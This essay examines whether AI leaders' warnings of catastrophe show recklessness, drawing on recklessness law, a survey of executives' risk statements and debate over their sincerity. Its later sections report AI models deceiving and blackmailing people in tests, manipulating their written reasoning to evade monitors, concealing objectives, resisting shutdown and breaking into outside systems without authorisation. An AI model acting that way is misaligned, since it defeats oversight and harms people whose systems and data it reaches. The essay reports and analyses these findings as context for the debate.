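# Whether AI leaders' public warnings of catastrophe show recklessness

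## The accusation, and what recklessness means

The heads of the companies building the most capable AI have said publicly that their work could end in catastrophe, even human extinction, and they have continued it. Critics accuse them of recklessness, which means knowing about a grave risk and taking it anyway. The charge is mainly moral, though much of its structure comes from criminal law.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) makes the charge with an analogy in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. A passenger is riding in a taxi with two close family members when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills all four people in the car. Nobody sane would agree. If each of them has forty years left to live, a 1% risk of death means an expected loss of nearly five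 months per person, in exchange for five minutes saved.

Häggström then turns to Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 had to decide whether to release a new model, GPT-5. Like the driver, Altman wanted something good, a useful product for many millions of people, and had to weigh it against a much larger possible harm. In his case, the harm was that an AI would take control of the world from humans and perhaps kill everyone. Häggström grants that the cases differ. The passenger knows the probability of a crash, while nobody has a reliable figure for the risk from a new AI model. The possible benefit and the possible harm are both vastly greater in the AI case. The driver also asks first, which Altman did not do.

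Häggström thinks each of these differences gives Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. The missing permission plainly does, but the other two are less clear. The unknown probability might turn out to be tiny, and a defender of the companies would point to the enormous benefit. On the probability, Häggström replies that the burden is on developers to show, before release, that the risk is small.

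OpenAI released GPT-5 that same month without catastrophe, but this does little to show that the release wasn't reckless. A driver who jumps a gap and lands safely was still reckless to jump. Häggström compares this to the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them investigated and found it very unlikely, but wrote that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. We now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people in charge did not know that when they went ahead, and recklessness depends on what a person knew at the time.

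### What the companies build, and why it might be dangerous

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other frontier AI companies train the most capable AI models and sell access to them. A model learns its behaviour from enormous amounts of data, and no programmer writes out its aims line by line, so it may pursue aims that its developers did not intend. Researchers call this misalignment.

Häggström's case for taking misalignment seriously begins with the premise that humans, as products of imperfect evolution, are nowhere near the limit of possible intelligence. A machine far better than people at the skills needed to gain control of the world is therefore possible, and perhaps not far off. Its goals may be quite different from human welfare unless its developers manage to align them. Almost any goal would give it reason to keep itself running and gather resources, which could bring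 it into conflict with people. Häggström considers the timing the premise most open to reasonable dispute. He also cites laboratory findings in which current systems behaved in badly misaligned ways despite their developers' efforts to prevent it.

Misuse is a separate danger that does not require a misaligned model. Someone could use an obedient model to design a biological weapon, for instance, or to break into the computers that run a power grid. Häggström describes OpenAI's first framework for testing its models before release as covering cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. "Catastrophe" can therefore mean mass death, permanent loss of human control over AI, or extinction. Häggström has the last two in mind, whereas misuse most obviously threatens mass death.

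### Four levels of fault

American criminal lawyers sort guilty states of mind into four levels. The scheme comes from the *Model Penal Code* (1985), which the American Law Institute, a private law-reform body, adopted in 1962 as a model for state legislatures. Herbert Wechsler, the institute's director, counted 34 state codes that the model had influenced in some part. The case of a driver with bad brakes who hits a pedestrian illustrates the four levels.

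- He acts purposely if hitting her is his aim. He chooses the car with the bad brakes because he wants it not to stop.
- He acts knowingly if he does not want to hit anyone but is practically certain that he will. The brakes have gone completely, the street is steep, a crowd fills the crossing at the bottom, and he sets off because he is late.
- He acts recklessly if he knows that the brakes might fail and drives through town anyway, hoping that they hold.
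- He acts negligently if the danger never occurs to him, though it should have. The pedal has felt soft for weeks, and any reasonable driver would have gone to a garage.

In *Borden v. United States* (2021), a plurality of the U.S. Supreme Court listed the levels in this order, from most to least blameworthy. The plurality reasoned that reckless people show too little concern about a risk of injury but do not aim their conduct at anybody. That fits the charge against AI leaders, because critics don't accuse them of wanting a catastrophe or of being practically certain of one.

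Recklessness and negligence involve the same kind of risk, but recklessness requires awareness of it. Where a statute names no state of mind, the Code sets recklessness as the minimum, so the driver who knew about his brakes can be guilty and the driver who never thought about them cannot. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains that state's version of the four levels, calls negligence the least condemnable because the defendant was inadvertent. Under the Code's definitions, someone who had never thought about AI catastrophe could at most be negligent about it. Critics say the leaders' warnings show the awareness that recklessness requires.

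### The definition, part by part

Under section 2.02(2)(c) of the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a person is reckless if he or she "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and doing so is a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would act in the same situation. A charge of recklessness fails if any part of this definition is not met.

Conscious disregard means being aware of a risk and acting despite it, which a person can do without being callous. In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, the philosopher R. A. Duff points out, about a similar English definition, that a reckless person may regret taking the risk and hope that no harm follows. An AI leader's evident worry therefore does not rebut the charge, and may help to prove it.

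A risk can be substantial without the harm being likely. A skier named Hall ran into another skier on Vail mountain, in Colorado, and killed him. A county court dismissed the charge of reckless manslaughter, and the district court upheld the dismissal because Hall's skiing had not been "likely" to cause a death. The Colorado Supreme Court reversed that decision in *People v. Hall* (2000), holding that judges must weigh the likelihood of the harm together with its magnitude. By that reasoning, a chance of a few per cent would seem more than enough when the harm is human extinction, and a much smaller chance might be enough. But there must be some probability below which even a risk of extinction isn't substantial. Häggström observes that even crossing a street has some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, and nobody thinks pedestrians are reckless for that reason.

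The jury acquitted Hall of reckless manslaughter and convicted him of criminally negligent homicide (Colorado Court of Appeals, 2002). Jurors don't give reasons, but under the Code's scheme negligence, like recklessness, requires a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The most likely explanation is therefore that they doubted Hall had been aware of the risk.

Most of the argument about AI concerns the word "unjustifiable". The Code's drafters gave the example of a surgeon who knows that an operation will very probably kill the patient, but reasonably believes that the patient has no safer chance. The surgeon is not reckless to operate, even though the risk is enormous. Duff adds that even a small risk of minor injury can be reckless if the act does not do enough good. He discusses a martial artist, Mr Shimmen, who aimed a kick just short of a shop window to impress his friends. Shimmen left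 a margin of two inches instead of two millimetres and believed that he had removed as much of the risk as possible, but he broke the window. In Duff's view he was reckless, because he knew that some risk remained, and showing off does not justify even a slight risk to someone else's property. A person who takes precautions still needs a justification for the risk that remains.

Thinking the risk worth taking does not help the risk-taker either. On the orthodox view, as Duff explains it, courts judge a person on the facts as she believed them to be, but by standards of value that she does not set. If a leader believes that a rival would build the same system within months, that belief counts in judging him because it is about fact, but his opinion that the gamble is therefore acceptable does not count.

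The requirement of a gross deviation leaves the most to judgement. The Code lists the factors to weigh, which are the nature and degree of the risk, the purpose of the conduct and the circumstances known to the person, but it gives no formula for weighing them. The Code's reporter, in a passage that the Hawaii State Legislature quotes, conceded that any statement of the final test would beg the question, and left juries to decide whether the conduct deserves condemnation. AI adds the difficulty of choosing whom to compare the leaders with. A leader may not deviate at all from the conduct of the heads of rival companies, who are doing much the same thing, yet may deviate a great deal from that of other people responsible for strangers' lives, such as surgeons or aircraft designers.

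### The English rule

English judges settled on a shorter test in *R v G*. Two boys aged 11 and 12 lit some newspapers in the yard behind a shop, threw them under a plastic dustbin and left. The fire spread and did about £1 million of damage. According to the Law Gazette's round-up of rulings, *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, both sides at the trial accepted that neither boy had realised it might spread. The judge followed an earlier decision, *R v Caldwell*, under which a person who gave no thought to a risk was reckless if a reasonable adult would have found it obvious, and the jury convicted both boys.

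The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, allowed the boys' appeal in October 2003. The judges held that someone who fails to see a risk may be stupid or unimaginative, but should not be convicted of a serious crime for that. They made an exception for people who fail to see the risk because they have chosen to get drunk. Since then, a person has been reckless about a result only if he was aware of a risk that it would occur and taking that risk was unreasonable in the circumstances known to him. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Criminal Damage* guidance gives prosecutors this definition.

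The English test does not use the words "substantial" or "gross". For some offences in South Australia, the accused must have known of a substantial risk and acted "without adequate justification", according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness in Australia and other common law jurisdictions*. All three tests require that the person was aware of the risk and lacked a good enough reason for taking it.

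Duff, who wrote before *R v G*, argued that a person who is unaware of a danger can still be reckless through "practical indifference", for example if he fails to notice the danger because he does not care about the people he endangers. If Duff is right, a leader who had never spoken or thought about catastrophe might still face the charge of recklessness, and the warnings would matter less than both sides suppose.

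### The moral word and the legal one

In ordinary moral speech, "reckless" is closer to Duff's usage. People call a driver reckless if he speeds past a school without thinking about the danger, whether or not he hits anyone.

A prosecutor has to show much more, and must prove every element beyond reasonable doubt. Reckless manslaughter requires a death, and under the Code that death must be one that would not have occurred without the defendant's conduct and broadly of the kind he knew he was risking. Who was in danger can also matter. In *People v. Griego* the Colorado Supreme Court held that attempted reckless manslaughter and attempted second-degree assault apply only where the defendant endangered "an actual, discernible person", and that endangering people in general is not enough. The potential victims of an AI catastrophe are the public at large, so a leader could be reckless in the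 moral sense without having committed either of those crimes.

To accuse someone of recklessness in the moral sense is to say that they knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and went ahead anyway, in a gross departure from acceptable conduct. This is the core of the legal definition, without the rules about victims, causes and proof.

### The accusation in steps

Applied to the leaders of frontier AI companies, the accusation runs as follows.

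1. They are aware that what they are building could cause a catastrophe.
2. Their own decisions add substantially to the risk of one.
3. Nothing justifies that added risk.
4. They proceed.
5. Proceeding departs grossly from acceptable conduct.

Added risk here means the probability of catastrophe if a company proceeds, minus the probability if it does not. Suppose a leader puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and thinks it would be 19% if his company closed. By his estimates, the added risk is one percentage point. If he instead thinks the chance would be 22% without his company, the added risk is negative, and the accusation fails on the facts as he sees them.

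Häggström treats the leaders' awareness of the risk as easy to establish and gives it one paragraph. He writes that they have talked about extinction so much that ignorance is "untenable" as an explanation of what they do. He spends far more of the paper on how much risk is tolerable, whether the public has consented and whether the companies' safety tests work. He needs those arguments because a public warning is direct evidence only of awareness.

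If the surgeon and the taxi driver each told the person in their care, "This may kill you," both would be aware of the risk and candid about it, but only the driver would be reckless. No one could tell that from the warning alone, without knowing what the risk was for and whether a safer option was available.

A warning also doesn't establish that the speaker's own company adds to the risk. A leader who warns that AI could end humanity may well be talking about the technology as a whole, and the warning could be just as true if his company made no difference. The models that companies release show that they are proceeding, whether or not their leaders issue warnings. Whether proceeding is a gross departure depends on a standard that the speaker does not set. A statement is fallible evidence even of awareness, since people exaggerate and change their minds.

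A warning can still be indirectly relevant to whether taking a risk is justified. If that depends on the facts as the risk-taker believed them, a leader who sincerely puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% needs a far stronger justification than one who puts it at 0.1%, even if they run identical companies.

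## What AI leaders have said about the risk of catastrophe

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put a percentage on the risk of catastrophe from AI. Sam Altman's best-known warnings contain no number, and neither does the statement about extinction that he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed in 2023. Many of the leaders' remarks were answers to questions in interviews or on stage, and some press reports have made them sound more definite than they were.

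### Altman's early warnings

In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman was running Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups. His blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015) opens with the claim that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought a disaster such as an engineered virus was more certain to happen, but unlikely to kill everyone. He wrote that a machine might want resources that people were using and remove them without ill will, as people wash bacteria off their hands. Altman gave no date, but he called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to accept the danger and then assume that such a machine would never arrive or was certainly very far off.

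Altman made his most notorious remark that June, on stage at an Airbnb conference. Weinberger (2015), in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm*, quoted him as saying that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* gives a fuller wording, in which he began with "I think" and said that AI would "sort of" lead to the end of the world. Because he hedged and ended with a joke, the remark is weak evidence that he thought doom was the most likely outcome. But he does seem to have taken the danger seriously. Weinberger also reported him saying that if he were President Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such work.

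In January 2023, less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, an audience member at an event asked Altman, the company's head, for the best and worst cases for AI. According to the machine-made transcript, StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview (2023/01/19)* (2023), he said that the good case was so good that anyone describing it would sound crazy, and that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". He did not say how likely he thought the bad case was, and immediately added that in the short term he worried more about accidental misuse than about an AI that decides to be evil. Earlier in the interview, he had said that OpenAI was releasing its models because society would adapt better to weak systems arriving gradually than to a very powerful one arriving all at once.

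### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* for experts and public figures to sign. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed. So did Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist of Google DeepMind (AGI, artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that matches people across most intellectual work). Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and two co-founders of xAI also signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, and no leaders from Meta had signed.

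This one-sentence statement is the firmest evidence in the record. It names extinction as the outcome, and the signatories agreed to a fixed text, so the wording cannot be put down to a careless answer or a bad transcript. It commits them to very little else. Someone who put the risk at 0.1% and someone who put it at 50% could both have signed. The statement gives no date and does not mention the benefits of AI or whether the signatories' own companies should slow down or stop.

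### Amodei's percentages

Amodei has put a number on the risk at least three times. In July 2023, when an interviewer at a Fortune conference in Utah asked whether he was an optimist or a pessimist, he guessed that things would go really well but saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong", as Oreskovic (2023) reported in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*. At the same event he said that bias and misinformation were already problems, that serious misuse of models in fields such as biology might follow in a couple of years, and that systems too autonomous to control would come later. He described existential risk as the extreme end of that last worry and advised people not to "freak out about" it, because it was not going to happen tomorrow. He did not say which of these problems would count as going wrong.

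That October, on *EP 82* (2023) of The Logan Bartlett Show, a technology investor's podcast, he put the chance at 10 to 25% that something would go "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023). *Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* (2023), from the conservative media site NewsBusters, turned this into a one-in-four chance of "wiping out humanity". That version uses only the top of his range and replaces a catastrophe for civilisation with extinction. A war or a permanent dictatorship could be such a catastrophe and still leave most people alive.

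At an event in Washington in September 2025, an interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom), the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) explains p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei answered in looser terms. His two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no chance of anything in between, so he probably meant them as rough estimates.

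The wording changed across the three answers, and 25% was already the top of his range in 2023, so the apparent growth in his pessimism may not be real.

### Musk and Google's chief executive

Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade and has put his p(doom) as high as 20%, according to Axios. In July 2025, after xAI released its model Grok 4, he said that the outcome would most likely be good. He added that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would not be, because he would at least like to be alive to see it. This explains his attitude to the risk he faces himself, but it gives the other people who would bear that risk no reason to accept it.

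Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google, which owns Google DeepMind, said on a podcast in 2025 that he was optimistic about the p(doom) scenarios but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Axios quotes no figure from him. In a television interview in April 2023, he had said that the downside of AI was humanity losing control of it. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* recounts that the broadcaster, in a voice-over, took him to mean disinformation and fake images. It is hard to tell whether he did.

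### Softer words, and leaders who dismiss the risk

Altman changed his tone within months of signing the extinction statement. In November 2023 he said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct" and that the world was heading for its best era ever. Obsolete's survey of executives' statements pairs this remark with his September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, in which the only downside he specified was upheaval in the labour market. Neither statement contradicts his earlier warnings outright, since a person can expect humanity to survive and still think there is a 5% chance it won't.

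Amodei also shifted his emphasis. In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a roughly 14,000-word essay on how good a future with AI could be. The next month he told a conference that the models then available were not smart or autonomous enough to pose much serious risk to people, though he stressed how quickly they were changing, according to Fortune (2024). Because this remark was about existing models, it is consistent with a high estimate of the risk from later ones.

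Obsolete attributes the softening mainly to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators as the companies grew, but acknowledges that the leaders' views may really have changed. Amodei later wrote that concern about AI risk became politically unfashionable after 2024, but that Anthropic kept giving the same cautious advice.

When Altman discussed the dangers in this period, he tended to talk about competition too. In July 2025 the podcaster Theo Von asked him whether AI development should slow down. Altman described a race between the leading companies and said that the values guiding development now would have effects for generations, Fortune (2025) reported. In 2023 he had written that a misaligned superintelligence could do "grievous harm to the world" and that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in the technology could do the same.

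The heads of several larger technology companies never issued such warnings. Obsolete collected their statements up to 2024:

- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". In 2024 he said only that nothing in development for the next year came close to posing an existential risk.
- Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018, and said in 2023 that AI tools were much more likely to save people than to destroy them.
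- Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, or arriving fast. His chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the extinction statement.
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models, told a journalist in 2023 that AI was no different from a microwave oven in how it worked.

These remarks are all more than two years old, and the models have improved greatly since. If the speakers believed what they said, they were not consciously disregarding the risk at the time, though they may have been negligent.

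In April 2026, after someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, objected to alarming talk about AI. He said that some of the conversation was "not necessarily responsible". Gizmodo responded that the heads of the AI companies had started that conversation.

### The warnings of 2026

Amodei returned to the dangers of AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page essay published on 26 January 2026. He writes that nothing in it is meant to convey certainty "or even likelihood", and that humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively and carefully. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the essay in stronger terms, as a warning that superhuman AI would cause "civilization-level damage" unless people intervened quickly.

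He asks the reader to imagine a country of 50 million people appearing in about 2027, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. The people represent copies of an AI model that he thought might be only one or two years away. He has five worries about such a country. It might have hostile aims of its own, terrorists might hire its people to build weapons, or a dictator might use it to seize power. Even if it was peaceful, it might put much of the world out of work, and it would change life so quickly that other harms would follow.

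He takes a middle position on the first worry, misalignment. He rejects the argument that training will inevitably make powerful models seek power, and he does not accept theoretical arguments that misalignment is even probable. But he argues that developers grow models more than they design them, and models have already deceived and blackmailed people in tests with staged scenarios. He concludes that misalignment is "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening", but does not give the probability.

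In the same essay, he explains why he is carrying on. He expects a "hugely better world" if humanity gets through, and he calls the idea of stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would keep going. But he thinks that denying those countries advanced chips could give the democracies a few years to proceed more carefully.

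AI leaders' warnings grew sharper again after the summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, and days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing. On 6 September OpenAI published *An Alien Mind*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026). He writes that he strongly expects progress to continue to the point where AI systems increasingly drive their own development, and he worries that nobody is prepared for the consequences.

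Pachocki is concerned that researchers cannot be sure how a model will behave in new situations, because they train it to behave well in ones they can foresee. OpenAI's main safeguard has been to read the reasoning that models write out as they work and look for signs of bad intentions. Pachocki writes that this is becoming less reliable, because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

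Pachocki concludes that no laboratory has solved these problems well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Read literally, this means the limit is still a little way ahead, though a critic might quote it as a confession that OpenAI was already acting irresponsibly. He adds that he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. He also thinks there is a good argument for training smarter models quickly, which is that people will need them to defend against other, more dangerous AI, but he insists that this need must not become "an excuse for recklessness". He hopes for benefits such as new therapies and material abundance, but thinks most attention should go to surviving the transition.

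OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because Pachocki sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Yet he says this does not mean that researchers as a whole should greatly accelerate such research.

Less than a week later, Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). The warning came with a plan for slowing the industry down. Altman then named two ways AI progress "could go very badly" (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*): a loss of control over alignment and a dangerous concentration of power (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*).

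On 30 November, Altman called in a post on X for limits on how far superintelligent AI may surpass people, and said these limits could rise as safety measures improved. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, found the complaint comical coming from the head of OpenAI. In a company blog post the same day, Altman wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI", citing faster scientific discovery, new treatments for disease and stronger national security.

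### Why the numbers cannot be compared

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Probability | Bad outcome | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Altman | "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | None | Extinction | None |
| June 2015 | Altman | AI will "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world" | "Most likely", half in jest | End of the world | None |
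| January 2023 | Altman | The bad case is "lights out for all of us" | None | Apparently extinction | None |
| May 2023 | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Legg and others | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" | None | Extinction | None |
| July 2023 | Amodei | A risk "that this will go wrong" | 10 or 20% | Undefined | None |
| October 2023 | Amodei | "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | 10 to 25% | Catastrophe for civilisation | None |
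| By September 2025 | Musk | p(doom); Axios gives the figure without his words | Up to 20% | Not defined by Musk | None |
| September 2025 | Amodei | "things go really, really badly" | 25% | Undefined | None |
| January 2026 | Amodei | Misalignment is "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening" | None | Up to extinction | None for the harm; powerful AI perhaps in 1–2 years |
| September 2026 | Pachocki | No lab can keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" | None | People lose control of the future | The next few years |
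| September 2026 | Amodei | A swarm of agents might take over the internet (reporter's paraphrase) | None | Loss of control of the internet | Six months to a year |
| November 2026 | Altman | "we must ensure that people remain in control of the future" | None | Loss of human control | None |

None of the percentages in the table comes with a time span, and the quoted statements that specify extinction don't include a percentage.

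The missing dates matter to anyone judging a decision to release a model this year. If a leader means a 20% chance of catastrophe over the next ten years, spread evenly, the risk is about 2.2% a year. If the 20% covers the next century instead, the risk is about 0.2% a year.

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. His figure is lower than Amodei's 25%, but it may well be more frightening, because Amodei's has no deadline and could include disasters that most people survive.

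The percentages also come without stated assumptions. Amodei did not say whether his 25% assumed that governments would pass strong safety laws or do nothing. Neither he nor Musk estimated the risk if his own company stopped developing AI, so nobody can work out from these answers how much risk either man thought his company was adding.

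## Whether the leaders believe their warnings, and what awareness adds to blame

A leader who says that AI could end humanity is consciously disregarding that risk only if he believes what he says. Many critics of the AI companies think the leaders don't believe their warnings, or that they give them for reasons unconnected with belief. If the leaders are not worried at all, the charge of recklessness fails and critics need a different one.

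### The marketing explanation

The simplest version of the argument is that the warnings help to sell the product. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies with such high valuations have to be selling something extremely powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could wipe people out. He jokes that an AI that can end civilisation can surely deal with your work emails. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, also thinks that stories about escaping AI agents attract press coverage and impress investors.

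Other critics suspect that the leaders issue these warnings to win favourable regulation. Bode writes in *Selling You The End Of The World* that executives want to scare lawmakers into passing rules that the companies get to write. Expensive testing requirements, for example, would be a far heavier burden for a start-up than for OpenAI. Stoller (2026) argues in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* that letting the builders of AI decide how to govern it is a more immediate danger than extinction.

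A third suspicion is that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI is already doing. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that the companies were saying "look over here" while they damaged the environment and exploited workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing of that September's warnings suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. But she thinks speculating about what the executives believe is a waste of time, and her argument would hold even if they were all sincere. It also suggests a different charge of recklessness, based on harms that are already known rather than on anybody's p(doom).

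All three versions give the leaders a motive for issuing warnings, but a motive doesn't show that they are insincere. A locksmith who earns more when people fear burglars may fear them too. Serazio accepts this, and thinks that the risks can be real and that the warnings are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not".

Obsolete argues that if warnings were simply good for business, more executives would presumably issue them, yet the heads of the largest technology companies have mostly dismissed the danger. It also recounts, from a book by the journalist Cade Metz, that Mark Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 hoping to get him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. Ten years later, Google, OpenAI and Meta all fought a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules. Bode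 could reply that the companies only want rules that don't constrain them, which is consistent with their opposition to the bill. The effect on investors is also uncertain, since Lennard herself notes that AI shares fell during the September warnings.

The marketing explanation fits Anthropic best. The company courts business customers by stressing how seriously it takes safety, and a supplier with a reputation for care can benefit when customers think the technology is dangerous. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) describes the combination of huge risk and huge potential as, in some ways, Anthropic's main selling point.

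### Evidence that they mean it

David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it was "demonstrably false" to call the fear of AI wiping out humanity a corporate publicity stunt, because researchers had held such concerns for decades, according to the record on openparliament.ca. He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. The fear is older than the AI companies, so their executives did not invent it, but an executive could still repeat it without believing it.

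Altman wrote his February 2015 blog post before he had an AI company to promote, so a sales motive is unlikely. But *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that in 2015 talented executives could win attention and tens of millions of dollars by calling AI a world-ending issue, because some funders believed it was one.

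The most direct evidence came from employees. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He said many executives and senior researchers chose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he heard them express fear in private.

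Two senior colleagues publicly supported him. Hubinger, the head of alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct and repeated that "we really do earnestly believe" AI could kill all humans. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on supervising models more capable than their supervisors, wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps within a few years. He added that more senior employees were generally more worried.

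Coxon had less reason than most to inflate the company's value, because he left two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That argument doesn't apply to Hubinger and Marks, who had not resigned. But Hubinger's admission would be an odd way to promote a company that markets itself as careful, since customers who read it would learn that Anthropic's head of alignment science could not say how to make its most ambitious product safe.

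These statements are better evidence about the staff than about the chief executives. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, in what Axios called a low-level job, though he had worked at OpenAI before that. He did not name the executives who were frightened. Marks's remark about senior employees supports the same conclusion, but it is a generalisation about what other people think. The best evidence about a particular leader is Amodei's reply to the resignation, quoted in *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026): "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Amodei was replying to someone who had just accused his company of acting irresponsibly, and this concession would be strange if he thought the danger was imaginary. It does not show how probable he thinks a catastrophe is.

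If Coxon is right about the executives, the marketing explanation is wrong, because they are making the danger sound smaller than they think it is, not larger.

### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the form a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the public. Risk factors, the things that could hurt shareholders' investment, took up 93 of its 335 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts them at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

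Anthropic's main statement about existential risk is hedged. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), the company wrote that people inside and outside it had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers did not build and run it with appropriate safeguards. This statement would be true even if none of the directors shared the concerns, and it gives no probability. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger to sound as much like a normal business as it can.

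Anthropic wrote that its own models produce a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. Misaligned models could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into the training of their successors, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company also disclosed that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

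Some of the disclosures concerned events that had already happened. Anthropic reported that its models had shown behaviour resembling blackmail and tried to resist being shut down. During cybersecurity tests, four of the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. In one case, the model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed the system's settings and opened an individual's personal information. The company said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

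Anthropic also told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than any single insurer, and potentially the whole insurance industry, could cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The warning gives no likelihood for such an incident, but it matters even to people who own no shares, because victims may have to bear much of the cost of a disaster that insurers can't cover.

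American law gives companies reason to take these disclosures seriously. SEC rules require a company to describe the material factors that make its shares a risky investment. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement misstates a material fact or omits one it should have included. The company, its directors, the officers who signed and the banks that underwrote the sale can all be liable. Everyone except the company has a defence if they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the document. Before the filing, The State of AI observed that talking about existential risk had carried unusually few consequences for Anthropic, and that its officers and directors would now have to put their names to what they said.

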